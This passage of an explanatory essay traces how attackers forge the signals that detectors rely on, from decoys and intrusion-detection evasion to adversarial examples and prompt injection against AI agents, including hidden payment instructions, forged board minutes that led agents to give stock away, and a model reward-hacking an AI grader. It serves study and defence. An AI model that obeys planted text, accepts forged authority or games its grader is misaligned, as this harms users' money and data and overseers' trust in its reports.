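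A defender's stock of interceptors matters as well as their cost. Suppose a city has eight long-range interceptors and needs two for each ballistic missile. If its crews fire all eight at a first wave of drones, half of which are decoys, they waste an average of four on decoys and have none left for the four ballistic missiles that follow. Ukraine has therefore tried to save its Patriots for ballistic missiles and other hard targets, and to use machine-gun teams, jamming and, increasingly, small interceptor drones against drones. These cheaper defences have a short range, so Ukraine needs many of them in the right places, and enough warning to move them there before the drones arrive.

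## Security filters and image recognition, from 1998

Air-defence crews who fire at decoys can waste missiles worth millions of dollars. Computer security filters also act on signatures, but these signatures are data, so an attacker can copy them at almost no cost and send them from another continent.

### Network monitors

An intrusion detection system searches a copy of a network's traffic for signs of an attack. In the 1990s, most of them looked for fixed pieces of text, such as the name of a program with a known flaw. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) showed that an attacker could make the detection system and the computer under attack receive different text.

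Traffic travels in packets, which the receiving computer puts in order after discarding any that break its rules. In an insertion attack, the attacker adds a packet that the security monitor accepts and the computer discards. If the monitor is searching for the signature ATTACK and only the monitor accepts an extra X, it may record ATXTACK while the computer receives ATTACK. In an evasion attack, the monitor discards a packet that the computer accepts, and so records ATTCK. Both methods keep the monitor from seeing the signature, while the computer still receives the full attack.

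A stricter monitor is less open to insertion but more open to evasion. Even a perfectly written monitor would make mistakes, because two operating systems can treat the same packet differently, and a computer that has run out of memory drops packets it would normally accept. The traffic alone does not show how a computer will treat a packet, so the monitor needs a second source of information about the computers it protects.

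Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products with an imitation of a well-known attack on web servers. All four detected it in its plain form, but none did when the packets arrived in fragments, and a skilled attacker could have eluded any of them completely. Ptacek and Newsham warned against ranking the products by the number of tests failed, because they had only limited access to one product and another was a general monitoring tool that users could program themselves. The results are specific to software from 1998, but the need for information from outside the traffic is more general.

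### Turning a filter against its owner

Some of these products could also block an address that seemed to be the source of an attack. But an attacker can forge the sender's address on many kinds of traffic, and could trick the product into blocking a network's own essential servers by faking attacks from them. A false alarm could then disrupt the network instead of only wasting an operator's time. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that automatic blocking might do more harm than good.

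The filters that some governments use to censor the internet have the same weakness. After detecting a forbidden request, several of these filters keep blocking traffic between the two computers involved, usually for two minutes or less. Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) forged forbidden requests that appeared to come from computers they controlled in Australia, India, Ireland, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The filters of China, Iran and Kazakhstan then blocked innocent requests from those computers. With each country's filter, the attack worked against every test location at least once.

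Maintaining such a block can take very little traffic. In China it took one 145-byte message every 90 seconds, or about 13 bits per second. In Kazakhstan, where the filter blocked a narrower set of connections, the attacker had to send 65,535 messages every two minutes, or about 634,000 bits per second. In Iran and Kazakhstan, the victim's own attempts to reconnect prolonged the block by restarting its timer. Bock and colleagues knew of no real use of the attack, but they thought it would be extremely hard to detect.

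China later added a filter for QUIC, a newer and partly encrypted way of carrying web traffic. In *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025) found that outsiders could make this filter block traffic between computers of their choice in China and abroad. They reported the flaw to China's computer emergency centre in January 2025 and received no reply. The filter later stopped blocking in both directions, but they found that the attack still worked from inside China.

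Antivirus software can likewise destroy what it should protect. Many scanners search files for short sequences of bytes taken from known malicious programs. In 2014 someone put the byte pattern of an old virus called Stoned into the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of transactions that users keep on their own computers. Microsoft's scanner identified the blockchain file as malicious and removed it. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) note that nobody knows who added the pattern or why.

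They also changed parts of known malicious files to see which changes stopped four commercial scanners from raising an alarm. On average, simple byte patterns could reproduce 38% of the signatures they recovered. Several of these patterns were ordinary text or traces of packaging software, and had little to do with what made the program harmful. When planted in harmless data, such patterns made scanners delete a user's emails, remove browser cookies and cover up evidence of password guessing. These attacks were demonstrations, and the blockchain case is the only real incident the study describes.

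Scanners can instead compare a hash, a short number calculated from a whole file. An outsider then cannot set off the alarm by adding a few bytes to a harmless file. However, changing a single byte of a malicious file also changes its hash, so an attacker can easily avoid a match. A byte pattern can match many variants of a program, but this flexibility makes it easier to forge.

### Spam filtering as a game

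Spammers change their messages to get past filters, so a filter's designer should expect the mail to change once the filter is in use. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a game in which both sides have costs. The filter was naive Bayes, then a standard method for detecting spam. It gives each word a score, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in genuine mail, and blocks a message whose total exceeds a threshold. The spammer's simplest reply is to add words with negative scores.

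In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for delivering a message and lost 1 for each word added. If a message is 6 points above the threshold and the best available words score −0.5 each, 12 words bring it down to the threshold, and the spammer gains 8 units overall. If the words score only −0.25 each, the spammer needs 24 and would lose 4 units overall, so the filter can deter an attack without making it impossible.

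Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that allowed for these changes. For each incoming message x′, the new filter considers every original spam message x that a spammer would have turned into x′ at the lowest cost, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the spammer would change into x′

The filter can then classify a message as probable spam if its innocent words look as if they were added to get it past the filter. The table shows the results for 481 spam and 2,412 genuine messages.

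| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by new filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Added words, at a cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms in place of suspicious words | 408 | 164 |

The new filter almost completely reversed the effect of added words. In those tests it blocked no genuine messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. It was less effective against synonyms. These results depend on generous assumptions: each side knew the other's costs, and the spammer prepared messages for the old filter without knowing about the new one.

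When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the spammer added the words that looked most innocent, the filter learned to associate them with spam, and the spammer stopped using them. Those words then began to look innocent again and the cycle kept repeating, so the filter's performance alternated between two levels. It still did better in every round than a filter that did not account for the spammer.

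Keeping a filter's details secret gives only limited protection. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of a fully informed attacker unrealistic, but showed that an attacker could learn enough about some simple filters to defeat them. They demonstrated this on real spam data.

### People who adjust to a rule

People also adjust their behavior to the rules that decide school places, jobs and loans, though most of them are not enemies of the person deciding. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Once parents know the rule, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

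In their game, a Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant then decides whether to change their features. The Jury wants to judge the original features correctly, while the Contestant wants to be accepted without too high a cost. If rejection is worth −1 and acceptance +1, a person who would be rejected changes their features whenever they can gain acceptance at a cost of less than 2.

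*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses a case in which everyone who scores at least 50 is qualified, so a pass mark of 50 produces no errors if scores stay as they are. For example, 1,000 applicants might have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each might be able to raise their score at a cost of 0.1 per point without becoming better qualified. If passing is worth 2 to them, applicants who would otherwise fail benefit from adding up to almost 20 points to reach the pass mark.

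| Pass mark | Accepted | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people who must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, nobody changes | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, people respond | 700 | 200 | 0 |
| 70, people respond | 500 | 0 | 200 |

Raising the mark to 70 restores accuracy, because only people who started above 50 find it worthwhile to reach 70. But the 200 qualified people who started between 50 and 70 now have to buy points too, spending an average of 1 unit each, half of what acceptance is worth.

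This solution also depends on points costing everyone the same. Suppose half the applicants are richer, so each point effectively costs them half as much and they can add up to 40 points. A mark of 70 then admits 100 unqualified rich applicants. A mark of 90 excludes them, but it also excludes 100 qualified poorer ones. Every mark between 70 and 90 produces 100 errors in total, split differently between the two groups. A decoy maker is like the richer applicants and can imitate so cheaply that a higher threshold mainly burdens the honest.

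Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule for an important class of cost functions, in which the cost of moving depends on the difference between a value for the new position and a value for the old one. The solution is then a threshold on that value, as in the example. For general costs, they proved that even finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers the weaker goal of finding a locally optimal rule.

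Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when they had estimated imperfectly how hard it was for spammers to change different features. Some features are hard to change because the message needs them. A spammer who removes the link to a malicious program may get the message delivered, but the message no longer serves its purpose. Such a feature distinguishes spam better than a word the spammer can easily replace.

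### Rewarding real improvement

A rule can also lead people to become better qualified. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) say that a rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise, on average, the quality the decision-maker cares about, and gaming if those responses change only the prediction.

Their example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and help to write. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule may lead applicants to improve. But if good engineers just happen to contribute more, applicants can add contributions without becoming any better. Records of past applicants may show the same correlation in both cases, so the company can't tell which case it is in from how well a model predicts using those records.

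Looking only at which features cause quality is not enough either, because people choose the cheapest response. Say that practice improves skill and skill raises a test score, and an employer looks only at the score. A simple version of Miller and colleagues' model gives the cost of changing practice by p and the score directly by s as

½[p² + 2kps + (1 + k²)s²]

where k describes how the two changes interact. If each extra point of score is worth 1, the cheapest response is s = 1 and p = −k. When practice makes it easier to raise the score (k = −0.5), people practise more and their skill rises by 0.5. When practice gets in the way of test tricks (k = 0.5), they practise less and their skill falls by 0.5. The test and the reward are the same in both cases.

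Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that reliably encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which. Roughly, anyone who could always find such a rule could map the causes by solving a series of these design problems. A method that always succeeds must therefore contain that causal knowledge, though a designer may still guess a good rule without a formal causal study.

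### Adversarial examples

The signatures that image classifiers learn from labelled pictures can be very different from what a person would look for. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make a classifier give the wrong answer. Pictures altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

Small changes to a picture can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. An attacker who shifts every number by 1/255, one step of brightness, in the direction that helps the attack moves the total by about 5.9. Random shifts of the same size typically move it by only about 0.015, because they mostly cancel out, so the chosen shifts are nearly 400 times as effective.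 Real classifiers are more complicated, but the example shows why good performance on noisy pictures is weak evidence of good performance against an attacker.

Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of these changes exploit real patterns in the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small change to the picture can reverse that correlation. For example, with labels of +1 and −1, a feature whose average product with the label is 0.2 helps prediction. If an attacker can always shift the feature by 0.5 in the wrong direction, the average falls to −0.3 and the feature misleads the classifier.

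Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on labelled pictures.
2. They altered each training picture slightly so that the classifier assigned it to another class, chosen at random. A dog might still look like a dog to a person but count as a cat for the classifier.
3. They relabelled the picture with the new class, so that most labels looked wrong to a person.
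4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The new classifier was right 63% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. It had apparently learned real features of cats from pictures that looked like dogs. This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another, since both may have learned the same non-robust features from similar data.

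Critics accepted the result but disputed how much it explained. In a discussion published by the journal *Distill* in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not carry useful features of the new class, which suggests that some adversarial examples are flaws in a particular model. Gabriel Goh found that traces of robust features explained part of the experiment's success with randomly chosen classes. Eric Wallace argued that the experiment showed a broader effect, in which a new model trained on an old model's wrong answers recovers what the old model learned. The experiment is good evidence that useful but fragile features exist, but weaker evidence that they account for all adversarial examples.

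### Defences that failed and defences that lasted

Many published defences seemed to work until someone designed an attack for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Attackers usually find harmful changes to an image by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the classifier's output. Seven of the defences made the gradient hard to use but did not remove the harmful changes. Attacks that worked around this obstacle defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

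Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented 13 more defences. This was a worse sign, because most of the designers had already tried to test their defences against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it. Their failure to break their own defences was evidently poor evidence that nobody else could.

Adversarial training lasted better. Developers repeatedly find the small change to each training picture that most increases the classifier's error, then train the classifier on the altered picture with its correct label. Like the Jury in strategic classification, they choose a model on the assumption that the opponent will make its best reply.

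Another approach, randomised smoothing, labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top answer has probability p > ½, it can be proved that no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) will alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.64. This holds even against an adaptive attacker, but a sticker on a road sign can easily exceed the limit.

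Progress has been slow on the standard test, in which attackers make small changes to pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, when the best ordinary classifiers were almost perfect on unaltered pictures. They estimated that with further scaling, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, partly because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

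*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences by themselves. The best agent defeated 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the 13% figure probably understates what an attacker could automate in late 2026.

### Altered signs and projected phantoms

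An attacker on a road cannot adjust every pixel of a car's camera image, and the viewing distance, angle and lighting keep changing. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier then classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 85% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had trained this classifier themselves, and it was not a complete commercial system.

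Researchers also made a Tesla accelerate towards 85 mph by putting tape on a 35 mph sign, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. The tape made the 3 look more like an 8, so a human driver might have misread the sign too, but they would probably have known that 85 mph was wrong for that road.

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi et al., 2020) showed that driver-assistance systems from Tesla and Mobileye responded to projected images of people or road signs. An image lasting an eighth of a second could be enough to fool the Mobileye system, and about half a second could be enough for the Tesla. The researchers proposed checking each apparent object's brightness, surface, depth and surroundings, because a projection that copies a sign's shape may still fail these checks.

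Results from one car may not apply to another. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested published sign attacks on commercial vehicles and found that some worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower. One likely reason is that many systems remember a sign after detecting it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to suppress it in nearly every frame. The same memory could help someone forging a sign, since a brief appearance might be enough. All these cases are demonstrations and do not show how often anyone has used such methods to cause a crash.

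### Image-guided weapons in Ukraine

Near the end of their flight, some cruise missiles compare the view from a camera or infrared sensor with a stored picture of the target. A common measure of similarity is correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated pictures. If a crew covers a fraction q of an aircraft's image with a pattern unrelated to the stored one but of similar contrast, the correlation falls to roughly 1 − q. A missile that required a correlation of at least 0.7 would reject the aircraft once the pattern covered more than 30% of the image.

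In 2023 satellite pictures and photographs showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian bombers. Observers first suggested the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as an example of how to confuse computer vision, saying many models had difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

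This explanation of the purpose is credible, but it includes no example of a weapon that missed because of the tyres. The attacker could store a newer picture that includes the tyres, and ground crews would then have to keep changing the pattern. A missile that fails to match the picture may still hit a parked aircraft by flying to its coordinates.

Video of Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 showed drones striking bombers that had tyres on their wings. But human pilots steered many of the drones through their cameras, and a person can recognise a bomber under tyres. The attack therefore also leaves open whether tyres work against a missile that relies on image matching.

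Decoys that fool people can also draw guided weapons. In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. According to that account, Russian drone operators saw the copies and passed on their positions. If so, the decoys fooled the people choosing the targets, and the missiles flew correctly to the coordinates they received.

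With many newer Ukrainian drones, a person chooses the target and software steers the final approach. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, describe operators who fly the drone to the area and draw a box around a target on the screen before the software takes over. The software keeps the drone on course when jamming cuts the radio link. A decoy has to fool the operator before the software locks on, but after that nobody can correct the drone if it loses the target or switches to something similar.

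Wilson and Donnelly also write that forces now place adversarial patches, patterns designed to disrupt image recognition, on or near military equipment. They do not link this claim to a particular attack or give a failure rate. Laboratory work makes it plausible that such patches work, but confirming an effect in combat would require knowing which software a drone used, what it detected and whether it would have hit the equipment without the patch.

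## Language-model agents and forged inputs, 2023 to 2026

The signals that trigger an AI agent are mostly text. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page, in an email or in a product review, can try to forge those signals, usually without breaking into a computer system.

### How an agent reads

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy an electric kettle for up to $60. The software around the language model sends the model one sequence of text containing the developer's standing instructions followed by the user's request. The model replies with a command to search for kettles. The software runs the search, adds the results to the end of the sequence and sends everything back to the model, which then outputs a command to open a shop's page. The software adds the text of that page to the sequence too. The cycle continues until the model outputs a command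 to pay.

Markers in the sequence usually show where the user's words end and a web page begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight. But this priority is only a tendency learned from examples. Nothing in the sequence stops a sentence in a kettle's description from influencing the payment command just as the user's sentence does. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to the mixing of developers' instructions and outsiders' data with no reliable boundary between them.

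The target class here is instructions from people entitled to give them, and the signature is wording that reads like an instruction. Honest text from outsiders can carry the same signature. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on malicious prompts by telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. Like an attack, this directive comes from an outsider and tries to change the agent's behaviour, so only its content shows that it is harmless.

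Forged text can also outlast the task in which the agent read it, because many agents save notes for later use. If the shopping agent reads on a dishonest page that a certain shop is the user's regular supplier, and saves this, it may find the claim a week later among its own notes, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. Baek and colleagues examined 22 attack studies with public materials and found that most of the evidence concerned single agents, and that persistent and long-running threats had been tested less.

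### From Bing Chat to live web pages

In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Kai Greshake and colleagues called prompt injection through outside material "indirect", to distinguish it from a user's own attempts to get a model to break its rules. They tested the indirect form on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Text they had hidden in a web page made the chatbot try to coax the user into revealing their real name. An agent that can make payments, send email or run programs may be able to do much harm without the user's cooperation, which a chatbot that can only talk would need.

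By 2026 researchers were looking for prompt injections on ordinary websites. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of what the public archive Common Crawl collected in one month, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. They then checked the matches, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Using two services that scan internet-connected servers, they brought the total to 15,387.

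| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it output nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or system instructions | 13 |

An injection can count under more than one aim. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections in the archive, and the main targets were programs that collect web pages automatically. The most common wording was an instruction for any AI reader to return random numbers. These operators use injections to defend against AI programs they see as intruders, so there are far more injections than attempted crimes.

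The survey by Khodayari and colleagues could find only injections worded like its search phrases. They report that 99% of the injections told the model to abandon its current task, but many of the search phrases were orders of that kind, so the figure is weak evidence about attacks worded differently. For example, a fake product review that gives no orders would not have matched.

Google searched Common Crawl with similar phrases and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. Attempts to steal data or delete files were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gave no underlying counts. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection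 Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

To test whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages supplied in four formats. Smaller models followed the injection in up to 8% of trials when the software had reduced the page to plain text. When the format kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The structure can show that a sentence is in a hidden comment rather than in the article. Part of the weakness therefore comes from how the software prepares the page for the model.

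### Forged instructions

In the kettle example, a dishonest shop could hide a sentence on its page that tells purchasing agents to add a $15 "safety registration" to every order. An agent that obeyed would pay $55 for a $40 kettle, and the user's $60 spending limit would not catch the unwanted fee.

A scam on the live web in 2026 worked in much the same way. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site posing as the documentation for a piece of programming software. Its operators had filled it with search terms so that agents looking for help with a coding problem would find it. In hidden text, they told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The site offered payment by card or cryptocurrency for the key, which was worthless.

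Zscaler, a security company, built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and tested it on the site with 26 models. Two Llama models from Meta and two Gemini models from Google paid. The test favored the attacker because Zscaler set no spending limit and told the agent to decide which tools to use. Zscaler reports only one outcome for each model, so the result does not show how often any of these four would pay, or whether the other 22 would always refuse.

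Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attacker may have kept payments between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's usual spending limit. Such small payments also mean that the attacker needs many visitors, which helps explain the effort put into search results. If one agent in a hundred paid $3, the site would earn $3 for every 100 agents it attracted.

Part of the scam's text stated false facts rather than giving orders. In a block of data meant for search engines, the site listed a licence, its price and the error it would supposedly fix. An agent trying to finish a coding task could infer from this that it should buy the licence. Forging an instruction is therefore harder to distinguish from forging evidence in practice than in theory.

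*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest held that year in which participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios, both by talking to the agents and by planting text in material the agents would read. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 caused an agent to break its rules, for example by releasing private data or making a forbidden payment.

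That is a success rate of about one in 30, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 30 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (29/30)ⁿ, or about 51% after 21 attempts and 97% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, since some wordings work far better than others and people copy them. Still, Zou and colleagues found that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. They also found little relation between a model's size or general ability and its resistance to attack.

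### Forged credentials

A dishonest seller can also claim a status that makes the shopping agent trust it, instead of telling the agent what to do. The page might describe the shop as the kettle manufacturer's official outlet, or a message that appears to come from the user might raise the spending limit from $60 to $500. The agent then draws its own conclusion, which would be right if the credential were real.

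Zscaler found a live example in a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site's hidden text described it as the verified, authoritative address, and its data for search engines named the real DeBank site as the publisher. Zscaler asked the same number of models to judge which addresses were trustworthy.

None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the official one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when Zscaler supplied other sources but left out the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when Zscaler supplied only the fake site. Having the genuine site for comparison seems to have helped, but two errors among 26 models are weak evidence. A user who already knows the official address also has less need to ask an agent for it.

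The best-known case of forged authority is a late-2025 test by *The Wall Street Journal* of an agent that Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had set up to run a vending machine in the paper's newsroom. A second agent acted as chief executive and was supposed to keep the business profitable. A reporter gave the first agent forged documents, including minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended the chief executive's powers and stopped all sales for profit. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and the first agent gave its stock away.

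The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt. Staff had already used ordinary persuasion to get the shopkeeper to give goods away, so the forged minutes were not the only cause. The test had no comparison run without the forged documents, so it is unclear how much they added to the debt. The test showed that a second agent is a poor check on the first if it judges the same document in the same way.

A click can also serve as a credential. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, a browser agent. The agent waited for the user to click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that a person had made the click. Another browser extension could forge one and make the agent read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had switched on a mode that skips confirmation, the agent did this silently. The attacker first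 had to get a malicious extension into the browser, so the attack was harder to arrange than planting text on a page.

The click and the board minutes, like the US Navy's rotating identification rods of 1939, did not depend on a secret, so an outsider could copy them.

### Forged evidence

A seller can also leave the agent's orders and the shop's status alone and change the facts on which the agent bases its choice. Suppose the shopping agent picks the kettle with the highest average rating. The best one has 4.6 stars, and the dishonest seller's has 3.9 stars from 50 reviews. The seller can take the lead with n fake five-star reviews if

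(3.9 × 50 + 5n) / (50 + n) > 4.6

which takes 88 reviews. With 500 genuine reviews at the same average, it would take 876. No review needs to contain an instruction, and the agent does exactly what its user asked.

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to false material of this kind. They placed a program between five agents and their tools to alter what the tools returned. In one set of tests, the agents judged whether each of 150 factual claims was true. Each agent received ten passages, of which one, three or five were false passages written by another model. The researchers measured the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding claims on which an agent gave no verdict.

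| False passages out of ten | Wrong verdicts, average of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9% |
| One | 40.2% |
| Three | 55.8% |
| Five | 57.9% |

A single false passage accounted for almost two-thirds of the total rise. An agent that weighed all ten passages equally should have been much harder to mislead. The average covers five models that differed widely. With one false passage, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was wrong 71% of the time, and the other four were wrong between 29% and 37% of the time.

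Style also affected how often false passages misled the agents. Passages in the neutral tone of a news agency did so 55% of the time, compared with 42% for formal passages full of citations and 37% for ones that read like rumours. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has made models less likely to accept overtly persuasive text. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

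They also report that agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") and 6.8% when it was confident. An attacker could then discredit a true claim by wording it more cautiously. The finding needs more support, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no such effect. In Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3 the error rate rose by 20 percentage points, but the published percentages look like fractions of about 15 claims, which would make the rise three claims per model.

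Another set of tests used traps instead of false claims. The agents searched a collection of 9,878 real scientific papers by following citations, and the researchers added fake papers that cited one another in a circle. An agent could waste its limited steps going round the circle without accepting a false claim. The shopping equivalent would be a ring of comparison sites that link only to each other. The table compares how often agents entered a trap with how often they gave wrong verdicts when half the passages were false.

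| Model | Wrong verdicts | Entered the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76% | 96% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55% | 6% |

Llama's 6% is misleading because Llama followed citations in only eight runs and entered the trap in seven of them. Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false claims and resisting traps are independent abilities, and that strength in one often goes with weakness in the other. Their figures give little support for a trade-off. Among the four models that used the tools properly, Claude did best on both tests and Qwen did worst on both, but four models are too few to settle the question.

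All five models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The tested agents also had no independent source to consult, so the results apply to situations where an attacker can alter an agent's only source of information, which are harder than most shopping tasks.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested several kinds of forgery in a simulated market where AI agents for 100 customers dealt with AI agents for 300 businesses. Some businesses used injected instructions, some claimed false credentials, and some invented popularity. When GPT-4o or either of two small open models chose for the customers, injected instructions diverted every payment to the dishonest business. False credentials and invented popularity also shifted the small models' payments. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the tactics.

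The customers' agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A dishonest seller can exploit this habit just as easily, even though a fast reply is not a forgery.

AI systems that grade other systems' work can approve responses that contain no answer. Developers often give a grader a question, the correct answer and a model's response, and ask whether the response is right. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found that graders often approved responses that consisted only of a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. In some combinations of grader and test, they approved such responses more than half the time.

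Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem when a training run failed. The model had stopped solving problems and produced only short openings of this kind, which its grader rewarded. This was specification gaming by the model being trained, but a contractor could exploit the same weakness by submitting the same phrase to a company's automated grader. The phrase probably works because good answers often begin that way, just as image classifiers rely on fragile patterns that do accompany the right label.

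### Demonstrations, attempts and losses

Reports of attacks on agents often fail to distinguish what researchers showed, what criminals tried and what victims lost. For example, an AI-written entry in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the two campaigns found by Zscaler caused financial losses. Zscaler's account describes payments only in its test environment, with no real money. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but according to SC Media none was for the small amount that the site requested. Card payments would not appear in the wallet, so there may be victims, but nobody has identified one.

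Two cases from 2025 show the difference. Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send company data to an outsider. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a widely used programming tool. On developers' computers, the malicious code prompted any AI coding assistants it found to search for files likely to hold passwords and keys. The attack exposed more than 2,000 secrets. The code also collected some of these without the assistants, so their share of the damage is uncertain.

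| Case | What is forged or misused | Status | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Instruction | Demonstration | None |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Instruction | Demonstration | None |
| Newsroom shop, 2025 | Rank | Test with real goods | Over $1,000, from several causes |
| Claude for Chrome, 2026 | User's click | Demonstration | None reported |
| $3 licence scam, 2026 | Instruction and evidence | Attempt | None confirmed |
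| Copy of DeBank, 2026 | Identity | Attempt | None confirmed |
| Nx, 2025 | Assistants on infected computers | Theft | Over 2,000 secrets |
| Binance, 2026 | Internal AI tool, method unclear | Theft | $6.3 billion |

In both confirmed thefts, the attackers were already running code on an employee's or developer's computer before they used an AI tool. Neither theft involved an agent reading a stranger's web page and handing over money. Such cases may go unnoticed, because a user who loses $3 to a fake licence fee may never check. Similarly, torpedoes that chased a noisemaker usually left no trace.

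### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denied. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the company's account of the preceding months:

- In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded software that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team.
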